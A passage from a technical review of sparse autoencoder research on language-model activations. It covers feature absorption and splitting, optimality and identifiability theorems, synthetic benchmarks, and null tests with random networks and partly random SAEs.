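The child's direction could instead be (0.71, 0.71), which also has length one but points halfway between the two features. This latent can rebuild (1, 1) by itself, with a value of √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is still exact, the dictionary still has two latents, and the penalty on "snake" is still λ. Only the penalty on "short" changes, falling from 2λ to about 1.41λ, so training favours the merged direction. The parent latent then stays off for "short", which is the kind of gap that Chanin and colleagues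 found in Gemma-2-2B. A TopK SAE has no penalty on the values, but merging can help there too, because one active latent replaces two, which allows another to be active.

The merger adds no reconstruction error only if the child never occurs alone. A lone child has the activation (0, 1), which the new dictionary cannot rebuild without negative values. The closest reconstruction has a squared error of 0.5. A smaller tilt is a compromise between sparsity and accuracy. If the child's direction is (0.32, 0.95), "short" needs 1.05 from the child latent and 0.67 from the parent latent, a total of 1.72, and the squared error on a lone child is only 0.1. This may explain why, in Chanin and colleagues' artificial data where the child sometimes occurred alone, the parent latent fired weakly instead of switching off.

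In this example the network represents "starts with S" on every S word, so the gap in the latent comes entirely from the loss.

### A condition on every optimal dictionary

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derives conditions of this kind without assuming anything about where the data come from. The loss is the average over inputs of

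‖Wz + b − x‖² + 2λ Σ zᵢ

where every zᵢ is at least zero and every direction has length one. This is the basic SAE loss with the penalty doubled for convenience. But Dorrell allows any code z, not just those that a simple encoder can compute, so the results describe an ideal SAE. They hold wherever no small change to the codes and directions would lower the loss.

One such change is a partial version of the merger. It lowers the parent's value slightly on every input where the child is active and tilts the child's direction to make up the difference. The reconstruction stays the same and the penalty falls. This fails only if the child is active on some input where the parent is already at zero, because the parent's value cannot go any lower.

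The general condition covers all the latents at once. For a latent d, let cos θ_d be the list of cosine similarities between its direction and every direction in the dictionary, and let z̄ be a code minus the average code. An optimal dictionary satisfies

−cos θ_d ∈ Hull{ z̄ / |min z̄| : z_d = 0 }

The division is separate for each latent, and the hull is the set of all weighted averages of the codes in the braces, which come from inputs where latent d is off. For a pair of latents d and e with an angle θ between them, it follows that

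1 − cos θ ≤ (largest value of e while d is off) / (average value of e)

Suppose d is a latent for dogs and e is a latent for labradors that fires with a value of 1 on 2% of inputs. Since every labrador is a dog, e is always zero when d is off, so the right-hand side is zero. The inequality then holds only if cos θ is 1, which would make the two directions identical. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain a strict parent and child as separate latents. If e were on and d off for even a single input, the right-hand side would be 1/0.02 = 50. The left-hand side is never more than 2, so the inequality would hold.

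Feature splitting avoids the problem by giving each breed its own latent and dropping the one for dogs. Absorption avoids it by restricting the dog latent to dogs whose breed has no latent. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a form of splitting. Both produce mutually exclusive categories, which satisfy the condition if their directions are at right angles and some inputs belong to none of them. Independent sparse features also satisfy it, so the loss does not distort every set of features.

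The parent latent's direction is also distorted when the dictionary has no latent for the child. Dorrell derives a similar condition on the reconstruction error, which implies that if the dictionary has a latent for dogs but none for labradors, the dog latent's direction must tilt towards the labrador direction, even if the network represents the two at right angles.

Given these results, feature splitting is only weak evidence that networks do not store general categories alongside specific ones, because the best dictionary would split the categories whether or not the network stored general ones.

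### Opposed pairs and endless splitting

The same approach explains an oddity in SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Dorrell cites a finding by Xiaoqing Sun and colleagues that some latents fire on 10% to 50% of inputs and that these dense latents come in pairs with opposite directions. The pairs disappear if the SAE can use negative values.

Suppose a single quantity has the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on five inputs. The latents code each value as its distance from the decoder's offset b. If b is 0, one latent can code all five values, with a total penalty of 10. If b is 2, the distances are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, so the penalty falls to 6, but this requires two latents, one for each side of the offset. If the values are instead 0, 0, 0, 3 and 4, the penalty is 7 with an offset of 0 and 10 with an offset of 3, so one latent is best. In both cases, the median is the offset with the lowest penalty.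 Dorrell proves that a quantity of this kind never needs more than two latents, and that when λ is small it needs just one if it is at its minimum on more than half of the inputs.

In this simple case, the switch from one latent to the other happens at the median of the training data. A different selection of text would move that point, even though the network's own scale stayed the same.

A wider dictionary has room for more merged latents, which can lower the loss. In the French cooking example, coding the activation (3, 4) as French and cooking takes latent activations that sum to 7, while a single latent that points straight at it needs an activation of only 5, so the sparsity penalty is smaller. A merged latent can similarly reduce the penalty for any input that activates two latents with different directions. At an optimum, the remaining error on an input has a component of exactly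 λ along the direction of each active latent, so two active latents with different directions leave an error longer than λ. Dorrell shows that an extra latent can lower the loss whenever some input has an error longer than λ. Splitting can therefore continue until each input activates at most one latent. Inputs that lie in the same direction from the offset can share a latent, and inputs within λ of the offset need none.

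No real SAE gets near that limit. One latent per input would mean billions of latents for the data Bricken and colleagues used, and the largest dictionary Templeton and colleagues trained had 34 million. The result shows that the loss favors more splitting as a dictionary grows, but not how much has occurred in a particular dictionary. It also makes it unlikely that splitting would stop on its own once an SAE with this loss had found the network's true features.

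### Checking the condition on GPT-2

Trained SAEs are not ideal, so Dorrell checked whether a real one satisfies the condition. The SAE has 24,576 latents and takes its input from layer 8 of GPT-2 small. About 3,700 latents fired often enough to test on roughly 65,000 tokens of OpenWebText, the collection of web pages the SAE was trained on. None of the 14 million ordered pairs of these latents violated the condition. Including rarer latents raised the number of pairs to 77 million, and there were still no violations.

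The SAE did violate it on unfamiliar material. English Wikipedia produced no bad pairs, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. One latent responds to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". On French Wikipedia it fires so widely that a grammatical latent for words like "as" never fires without it. In Python code, a latent for stray spaces became the parent of one that responds to islands and beaches in ordinary text. Dorrell also fed the SAE activations from other layers of GPT-2:

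| Layer | Pairs that violate the condition |
|---|---|
| 4 | 146 |
| 6 | 22 |
| 7 | 0 |
| 8 (the layer used in training) | 0 |
| 9 | 0 |
| 10 | 3 |

The violations show that the condition is not trivially true. But it is easy to pass, because one token with the child on and the parent off can be enough, even if the child fires alongside its parent 999 times in 1,000. The results fit the theory, but they don't show that the SAE is close to optimal. They also can't show whether GPT-2 has hierarchies, since an optimal SAE would hide strict ones. The condition is more practical as a warning, because if two latents become parent and child on new text, the labels researchers gave them on the old text probably no longer apply.

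### When the data allow only one answer

Dorrell's results concern which solutions have lower loss. Identifiability is the separate question of whether the activations and the stated assumptions allow only one solution.

Without further assumptions, data cannot determine which independent factors produced them. Francesco Locatello and colleagues, whose work Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite, proved that infinitely many other sets of independent factors, in which each factor mixes all the originals, would produce exactly the same data. In the simplest case, two independent factors follow the same bell curve. Plotted against each other, they make a round cloud, which looks the same however we turn the axes. Their sum and difference, suitably scaled, are therefore also independent and explain the data just as well, however much data we collect.

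Squires and Ravikumar (2026) give an even smaller example in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*. Suppose a network has only two possible activations, u and v, and each occurs half the time. In one model of how they arise, concept A is present three-quarters of the time, and when present it produces u with probability 2/3 and v with probability 1/3. Concept B is present the rest of the time and always produces v. In another model, concepts C and D are equally common, C always produces u, and D always produces v. Both models fit the activations perfectly. But when the activation is v, A and B are equally likely under the first model, while D is certain under the second.

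Sparsity can remove this freedom. If each of the two factors is usually zero, the round cloud becomes a cross, with most points on one axis or the other. If the axes were rotated, most points would take two values to describe instead of one, so only the original axes give sparse codes. The choice of axes therefore depends on the sparsity assumption, which is useful if the network is sparse but misleading otherwise.

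Sparsity alone is still not enough. Suppose the dictionary is already known and each code can use at most k latents. To guarantee that no activation has two such codes, no group of 2k directions may include one that is a combination of the others. The French cooking dictionary fails for k = 2, since 0.6 times French plus 0.8 times cooking gives French cooking, and (3, 4) has two codes. In practice, researchers use a stronger requirement called the restricted isometry property. For a small number δ and every sufficiently sparse code z,

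(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Wz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

so that codes and their reconstructions have nearly the same length. In a large dictionary there are far too many combinations of latents to check. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* checks only combinations that occur in the data, and proves that two SAEs that meet this weaker condition and reconstruct well must have nearly the same directions and codes, apart from their order and signs.

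The proof also requires that, for every feature, there are pairs of inputs that share only that feature. A strict child cannot meet this requirement, because any two inputs that share "short" also share "starts with S". The proof's guarantee therefore does not apply in the situation where absorption occurs.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* proves that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally well while activating different latents, so a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable readings. The paper's most elaborate SAE, with a stronger encoder and a training term that discourages overlap, agreed almost perfectly from run to run on artificial data built from sparse directions. On Pythia-160M, the sets of latents that two runs activated overlapped by only 37.5%. The paper attributes the low overlap to the difficulty of training, since this SAE reconstructed Pythia's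 activations best of all. Alternatively, Pythia's activations may not meet the conditions of the theorem.

### A theory of atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume the linear representation hypothesis is true and work out what SAEs should then find. In their version of the hypothesis, every activation is exactly Az(x), where the columns of A are M fixed directions and z(x) is a list of non-negative strengths, at most K of which are above zero. They also require that ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for some fixed γ > 0 and every v with at most 2K nonzero entries, so that no two sparse codes give the same activation.

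Earlier uniqueness theorems compared dictionaries of the same size and sparsity, but Peng and colleagues allow both to vary. They start with a dictionary that has M directions and uses at most K latents per input. They prove that any dictionary that meets the same requirements and reproduces the activations exactly needs at least K latents per input, whatever its size. Such a dictionary must use at least 2K latents on some input if it has fewer than M directions. If it has exactly M directions and uses at most K latents per input, it must be the original, apart from the order of its entries. They call the features in the original dictionary atomic.

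They compare the problem to choosing a vocabulary. Someone who often writes about French cooking could save a word by replacing "French" and "cooking" with "French-cooking". But to describe a French text about law, they would then need something like "French-cooking" plus "not-cooking", where "French" alone was enough before.

This argument works only if the other combinations occur. The theorem requires every set of K features to appear together, with strengths that vary freely. Real features probably do not meet this requirement, since few texts are in both French and Korean, and a feature for the word "short" never appears without the feature for starting with S.

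The second theorem, the recovery principle, is closer to practice because it covers dictionaries that are too small and reconstructions that are imperfect. Let pᵢ be the fraction of inputs on which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these fractions for all the features that are rarer than the m most common. An SAE with m latents, trained with the right K to within a constant factor of the lowest possible error, recovers every feature for which

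pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C does not depend on m or M. A larger dictionary leaves a smaller remainder T(m), so more features pass. The theorem again needs assumptions about the data, including that any feature sometimes occurs without any other given feature.

A third theorem covers hierarchies in which each parent has two children and always appears with exactly one of them. If the dictionary is big enough and K is large enough to include both parent and child, some latent fires when the parent is present and others fire for each child. The theorem guarantees when these latents fire but not their directions, because part of the parent's direction can move between the latents without changing when either fires.

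Three predictions follow. Many latents in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. SAEs trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both. A parent latent that disappears as the dictionary grows should return when it grows further. The last prediction conflicts with the usual view that larger dictionaries only divide features more finely.

### Testing the predictions

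Peng and colleagues tested them on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. The researchers embedded about 90 million texts and trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents. The number of active latents rose with size, from 32 to 128. They counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, and allowed each direction only one match in the other dictionary.

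Of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in every one of the five larger SAEs. When the researchers compared when latents fired instead of where they pointed, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. They also trained some of the Gemini SAEs again with a new seed, which gives an idea of how much agreement to expect:

| Latents | Gemini directions matched by a second seed | Gemini directions found in every larger SAE | Nemotron directions found in every larger SAE |
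|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 38.9% |

At 4,096 latents, 13% of the Gemini directions have no match when only the seed changes, and 27% lack a match in at least one of the five larger SAEs. Changing the size therefore leaves about twice as many directions unmatched as changing the seed, but most directions have matches in both cases, which is strong evidence against the idea that larger dictionaries learn an entirely new set of directions. However, persistence of about 70% is close to the best case. At 32,768 latents, fewer than half of the directions have a match in every larger SAE, even though there are only two larger SAEs.

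The theory does not predict 70% either. If feature frequencies fall off as one over the square of their rank, the recovery principle guarantees recovery of a number of features proportional to the square root of the dictionary size, which is 64 for a dictionary of size 4,096. Peng and colleagues call the guarantee weak and suspect that a better proof would improve it. For now, the experiments are consistent with the direction of the prediction but cannot test its size.

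For the second prediction, they trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text, including one drawn from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across pairs of collections. With principal component analysis, their baseline, at most 15% matched, and typically about 1%. This baseline is easy to beat because principal components with similar variances can rotate into one another after a small change in the data, so they would be unstable even if the embeddings contained no sparse features. The SAE result is still impressive for the collections that had no texts in common, but the fifth collection contained the other four.

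The clearest example of a returning parent is a latent for words that start with "a". In the Gemini SAE with 512 latents, one latent fired on at least 87% of the words in each of four groups, those beginning with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the nearest equivalent fired on all the "ah" words but only 24% of the "ab" words, 34% of the "ap" words and 39% of the "as" words. Latents specific to those three groups fired in its place, and their directions contained part of the "a" direction. With 131,072 latents, there was again a general "a" latent, which fired on at least 93% of each group, and all four groups also had their own latents.

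Peng and colleagues describe the intermediate latents as molecules, mixtures of atomic features that an SAE learns when it lacks the capacity to represent those features separately. But the largest SAE had both a larger dictionary and more active latents, 128 compared with 32 for the SAE with 2,048 latents. When the researchers gave smaller SAEs 128 active latents, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from too tight a limit on active latents. If so, the parent latent's return is better evidence about the effect of that limit than about the effect of dictionary size.

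### Why the two theories disagree

Dorrell proves that an optimal dictionary cannot contain a strict parent and child, while Peng and colleagues prove that a large enough dictionary recovers both. These theorems are consistent because they concern different losses and different data.

| | Dorrell | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Squared error plus a penalty on the values | Squared error, with at most K active latents |
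| Assumption about the data | None | Sparse sums of atomic features |
| Strict parent and child | Cannot both have latents | Both have latents if K leaves room |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | More splitting | More atomic features |
| Networks tested | GPT-2 small | Two embedding models |

In the "short" example, the merged latent has the lower loss under the penalty. Under a limit of two active latents, both codes for (1, 1) have zero error and therefore the same loss, so the better dictionary depends on other inputs. If "starts with S" sometimes has a strength of 0.5 while "short" has a strength of 1, the separate latents can reconstruct the resulting activation, (0.5, 1), but the merged dictionary cannot. Peng and colleagues assume that a child is sometimes stronger than its parent in this way, which favours the separate latents. If the limit were one active latent, the merged latent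 would again have the lower loss for (1, 1).

Earlier results fit this account. One of Ghosh and colleagues' ReLU SAEs still showed absorption although it used far more latents per token than most. Its penalty rewards merging however many latents are active. The largest Gemini SAE, by contrast, had no penalty on activation values and activated 128 latents for each input. It had over 100,000 pairs of latents, such as "food" and "potatoes", in which the general latent usually fires when the specific one does but also fires on many other texts. These pairs are not strict hierarchies, so they do not contradict Dorrell, but they show that general and specific latents can coexist.

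The theories also differ on what happens in very wide dictionaries. In Dorrell's limit, each input gets its own latent, which is possible because a training set is finite. Peng and colleagues assume that strengths vary continuously, so any two features that occur together produce infinitely many directions, and no finite dictionary can give each direction its own latent. A real SAE is somewhere between these cases, because its training set is finite but far larger than its dictionary.

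A missing general latent is weak evidence about the network until the SAE's user has tried a looser limit on active latents and a loss that doesn't penalize their values. Nobody knows the right K for a real network, or whether it has one. Because directions near the Golden Gate Bridge latent have so much in common, Peng and colleagues suspect that Templeton and colleagues set their penalty too high.

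It is also unclear how far the results for embedding models apply to models that generate text. An embedding model summarises a text in its final vector, whereas a middle layer of GPT-2 also holds intermediate results that later layers use. Some of the GPT-2 latents in Dorrell's test depended mostly on how early a token came in the text. Peng and colleagues suggest testing their predictions on such internal activations next.

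### Whether persistence supports the linear hypothesis

If embeddings are sparse sums of atomic features, latents should persist. The persistence that Peng and colleagues found is therefore evidence for this hypothesis, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely latents would be to persist if the hypothesis were false.

Latents could well persist across SAE sizes even if the embeddings contain no atomic features. All nine SAEs for each model share an architecture and a training method, and they learn from the same vectors. Suppose that the embeddings just form clusters, with many vectors near a few thousand common topics. A small SAE would lower its error most by pointing latents at the biggest clusters, and so would a larger one. These latents would persist, and the most common ones would persist most often, as Peng and colleagues observed. Similarly, SAEs of many sizes trained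 on the network that draws animals might all have a giraffe latent, although the network has no variable for giraffes.

Peng and colleagues compare their SAEs with k-means, a method that sorts vectors into clusters. As the number of clusters grows, all the clusters shrink, while larger SAEs keep about as many broad latents as smaller ones. But k-means puts each vector in exactly one cluster, so it cannot have a broad cluster that contains narrower ones. The comparison therefore shows that SAEs differ from k-means, but it doesn't show that the embeddings contain more than clusters.

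Agreement between the two embedding models is more independent evidence, because they are different networks. About 11,000 latents in each model's largest SAE, or 8% of the dictionary, fired on much the same texts as a latent in the other model's SAE. These latents are therefore less likely to be accidents of one network. However, both networks were given the same texts and the SAEs had the same design, so clusters in the texts could also produce the agreement.

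A null test could separate these explanations. Researchers could build artificial vectors with the same average, correlations between dimensions and clusters as the real embeddings, but with smooth random variation inside each cluster instead of sparse features. They could then train SAEs of the same nine sizes on these vectors and count the matches the same way. If about 70% of the directions at size 4,096 persisted again, persistence would be a product of the clusters and the shared method, and would be little evidence of atomic features. If only a few per cent persisted, the real embeddings would have to contain some further structure that SAEs of every size can find, and sparse sums of directions would be a good candidate.

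## Tests where the right answer is known

Researchers have run null tests on SAEs for language models and have also tested SAEs on artificial data generated from features they chose. These data are nearly always sparse sums of directions, as SAEs assume, so failures on them are more informative than successes.

### Artificial data with 3,200 features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active in each vector. They gave every SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the data. They then compared each random direction with the latent whose direction was closest to it.

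When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none, although they explained about 70% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The gap is surprising because BatchTopK differs from TopK only in applying the limit on active latents to a whole batch rather than to each input. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the gap to TopK's stricter limit, which leaves fewer other solutions for training to find.

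In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one vector in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four SAEs accounted for about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

These percentages weight rare and common features equally. With the frequencies used here, the most common 8% of features account for about half of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. When features are weighted by frequency, TopK did well and the other designs missed about half of all occurrences. But a researcher looking for signs of deception may care most about a rare feature.

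These data contained no noise, so the true features could have accounted for nearly all of the variance. None of the SAEs was close to the best solution, so their failures do not contradict the recovery theorem of Peng and colleagues. With a real network, nobody knows the best possible figure, and an SAE that accounts for 71% of the variance would look respectable, since Templeton and colleagues reported at least 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet.

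Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only be harder. Including the correlations between features that they left out would make the data harder, but their feature directions were also packed unusually close together. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in size, compared with about 0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activations. By a rough calculation, interference from 20 active features in 100 dimensions makes dozens of absent features look more active than a typical present one.

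### Too few active latents

The SAEs in that experiment at least had the right L0. As described earlier, *Sparse but Wrong* found that an L0 of 5 affected every latent when 11 features were active on average. A smaller experiment in the same paper used five features, with two active on average, and the first tended to occur with each of the others. The researchers started an SAE at the right answer and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each took on some of the first feature's direction.

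An SAE whose L0 is too low has to leave out some active features. It can reduce the resulting error by adding to each latent a little of the features that usually occur with that latent's own feature. When the researchers made the first feature less likely to occur with the others, the other latents included a negative amount of it instead. Most concepts rarely occur together, so this could affect nearly every latent in a language model's SAE. *Sparse but Wrong* suggests that a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative amount of the Harry Potter feature.

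The wrong dictionary also reconstructs better. In the data with 11 active features, at an L0 of 5, the true dictionary had a squared error of 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained one. The paper proves that when the L0 is too low, small changes to the true dictionary can lower the error, so training moves away from it even if it starts there. The usual plots of reconstruction error against sparsity would therefore lead researchers to reject a perfect SAE at a low L0.

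Nobody knows the right L0 for a language model, so the researchers looked for an indirect sign. Latents that mix in the same features should resemble one another, and in the artificial data the average similarity between decoder directions was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The researchers then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models the similarity rose sharply once the L0 fell below about 200. Probes limited to a few latents also worked best near an L0 of 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

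The agreement with probing is useful because probing relies on labels from outside the SAE. The similarity measure alone is less reliable, since it works best when the true features are almost at right angles. The artificial features were, but related concepts in a language model may well have similar directions. There may also be no single right L0. In another Gemma layer, raising the L0 from 200 to 750 seemed to make some latents cleaner and others more mixed. The results are a good reason to distrust an SAE with a very low L0, but not to treat 200 as correct.

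### Too few latents

A dictionary that is too small causes similar mixing, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call hedging. In the earlier example, "snake" has the activation (1, 0) and "short" has (1, 1). Suppose that "snake" is three times as common as "short" and that the SAE has only one latent. If the latent's direction is (1, 0), the squared error is 0 on "snake" and 1 on "short", an average of 0.25. If the direction tilts to (0.95, 0.32), the errors are 0.1 and 0.4, an average of 0.175. The tilted latent has the lower average error, although it matches neither feature. Dorrell derived the same tilt for any optimal dictionary that has a latent for dogs and none for labradors.

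Shrinking a dictionary to reduce absorption makes hedging worse. Unlike absorption, hedging comes from the reconstruction error and needs only a correlation between features. Matryoshka SAEs are also prone to hedging because their inner dictionaries are small.

To measure hedging in Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent had been carrying part of a feature that now had its own latent, its direction should change along the directions of the new latents. They measured this change and subtracted the change expected along 64 random directions. Hedging was by far the worst in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but was still above zero at 65,536, the largest size they tried.

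The random directions may be too weak a comparison. Old and new latents are trained on the same activations, which vary much more in some directions than in others, so their changes could overlap more than chance even without hedging. It is harder to explain in this way why the overlap falls steeply as the dictionary grows.

### A larger artificial test

Most artificial data sets are small and contain one complication at a time. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a public benchmark that combines several, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About two-thirds of the features belong to hierarchies in which a child can occur only when its parent does, and siblings cannot occur together. Features are also correlated, and some are much more common than others. On average, 34 are active at once. The recommended SAE has fewer latents (4,096) than there are features, because this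 is probably also true of SAEs for language models.

Each SAE latent was treated as a detector for the feature closest to it in direction. The best design, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained on the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. A linear readout could therefore have detected those features almost perfectly, but the SAEs did not learn to do so.

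Researchers sometimes suggest that SAEs fail on language models because the models do not represent features as directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that SAEs fail even when features are directions by construction, so the fault must lie in the SAEs and their training. Their result shows that SAEs can fail even when the linear representation hypothesis holds, but the hypothesis could still be false of language models, and both problems could occur together.

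The benchmark also reproduced several patterns seen in language models. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, had good latents despite poor reconstructions. Matching pursuit SAEs pick latents one at a time and subtract each from the activation before picking the next. They had the best reconstructions, but their latents matched the features poorly. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, the reconstructions improved while the latents got worse, apparently because these SAEs were using accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the error. This fits Bricken and colleagues' view that a weak encoder can be an advantage.

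These resemblances make the benchmark more useful for comparing designs, but they are weak evidence that language models are built like the artificial data, because the same SAEs might produce the same patterns on many kinds of data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they are correlated, and that real networks may contain structure nobody has thought to include.

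The ranking of designs is not settled even on this benchmark. Matryoshka came last of the four SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues ran on it. With 100 active latents, its average similarity to the true features was 0.375, compared with 0.825 for TopK. The two teams used different training settings and measured recovery differently, and the benchmark's creators did not test TopK. Still, the ranking reversed on identical data, so it probably depends heavily on how each team trained its SAEs.

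### Networks with random weights

Artificial data cannot show whether an SAE finds structure where a network has learned none. To test this, Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with random weights, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise that had the same average and spread as the originals. In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens at the start of the network. A third version was the model before training.

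A language model wrote a label for each of 100 latents per SAE, then used the label to judge whether the latent fired on highlighted tokens in passages of text. The labels for random networks often scored about as well as those for trained ones. Trained networks had a clear advantage in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed in larger ones. Reconstruction measures were often similar too.

A high average label score is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found something the network learned. But the latents from random networks were not necessarily artefacts. Even a random embedding gives each token its own fixed vector, and each position holds only one token, so the first layer receives a very sparse code made of directions. If some of that structure survives the later layers, a latent that fires on one word corresponds to something the random network represents.

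Heap and colleagues ran a control that supports this explanation. They gave a trained network fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so the same word had a different vector every time it occurred. The label scores fell almost to chance.

Random networks may also add some sparsity. In a small experiment, Heap and colleagues passed either sparse features or plain noise through a random two-layer network. SAEs could encode both sets of outputs with almost equal sparsity. The researchers left open which effect matters more in language models.

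Another measure did separate trained networks from random ones. For each latent, Heap and colleagues took the passages that activated it most and measured how widely its activity was spread over different tokens:

| Network | Label scores | Spread over different tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | High | Grows in later layers |
| Random weights | Often similarly high | Usually low |
| Trained, with noise in place of tokens | Near chance | High |

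A wide spread alone doesn't show that a latent is abstract, because latents that respond to noise also have one. A wide spread with an accurate label is more convincing, and only the later layers of trained networks had both.

Earlier studies had found larger differences. Bricken and colleagues reported that label scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Adam Karvonen and others, whom Heap and colleagues cite, found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. Concepts that are not explicit in the input make for a better null test, because a random network is unlikely to compute them. A knight fork, for example, is a relation between pieces that a network has to compute, whereas a random network can simply pass on a word such as "serendipitous", which is already a rare, distinct item in the input.

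### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues tried the opposite design, in which the language model is trained but part of the SAE is random. In one version, the decoder directions were fixed at random values drawn to match the correlations in the activations. In a second, less strict version, training could change each direction but had to keep its cosine similarity to its random starting value at 0.8 or higher. In the third version, the encoder weights were random and fixed, and training could change only the thresholds and the decoder.

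For BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, the results were:

| SAE | Variance accounted for | Probing accuracy with one latent | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

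Probing accuracy measures how well the best single latent predicts a property such as a text's language or sentiment, and guessing scores 0.5. In the editing test, the researchers might replace some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" to try to make the model say that Paris is in Japan but that Parisians still speak French. On labelling, the SAE whose directions stayed near their random start scored 0.88, and the fully trained one scored 0.90.

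The gaps were small, but no single version matched the trained SAE throughout. The version with fixed directions came closest on probing but did much worse on editing, and the softer version did the reverse. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons, using two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, with three training runs for each SAE. The trained SAE was significantly better on probing in 21 of them and on editing in 20.

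These SAEs were also less random than they sound. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of up to 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that point. The main "starts with S" latent in the absorption study had a similarity of only about 0.6 to the probe, and it classified S words fairly well. So a latent can be useful without a similarity of 0.8 to a feature, though Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random direction has practically no chance of starting that close to a given one. When they raised the minimum similarity to the starting point to 0.95, which limits the similarity to a feature at right angles to about 0.31, the editing score was still 0.68.

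Labelling and probing depend only on when the latents fire, and the two versions with a restricted decoder still had a fully trained encoder. The random encoder is therefore a better null for those two tests. Its latents were harder to label, with only about 30% scoring above 0.7 (guessing would give 0.5). Its probing accuracy of 0.64 may come partly from the size of the dictionary, because the activations contain information about language and sentiment, and the best of 73,728 random projections will probably pick some of it up.

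The experiment undermines the use of these scores as proof. If an SAE with a random part can score 0.88 on labelling, a score of 0.90 does little to show that training found the model's features. The trained latents might still be right, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. Although TopK succeeded on the artificial data, its partly random versions were also competitive with the trained one.

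### Testing the scores themselves

Artificial data can also show whether a score is reliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and compared their scores on standard tests with how well their directions matched the true features. Probing did reasonably well, and its rank correlation with the true quality was as high as 0.87 on one set of tasks, where 1 means an identical ordering.

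Two tests that delete latents did badly. One measures whether deleting latents damages the detector for one concept while sparing those for related concepts. At its usual setting, its scores barely correlated with the SAEs' true quality. The other measures whether deleting latents removes a misleading association from a biased classifier. It ranked a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the true features below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With larger deletions, better SAEs tended to score worse. On Gemma-2-2B, scores on both tests could fall as training continued.

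Even a valid score may be too coarse to distinguish better SAEs from worse ones. When probes could use 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE identified single features with over 99% accuracy, although the average similarity between latents and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 across these SAEs. So probing could give a partly random SAE and a fully trained one similar scores even if the trained one had much better directions.

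Chanin could not check labelling or the editing test in this way, because the artificial features have no meaning in words and there is no language model to edit. The partly random SAEs scored closest to the trained ones on these two tests, so it remains unclear how much a high score on either shows. Chanin also helped to create SynthSAEBench, so Chanin's judgment of the scores is not independent of that benchmark's assumptions.

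### Known variables in GPT-2

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) used a task that earlier researchers had already traced through GPT-2 Small, so the right answer was partly known for a real model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three variables describe each sentence: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of the two comes first.

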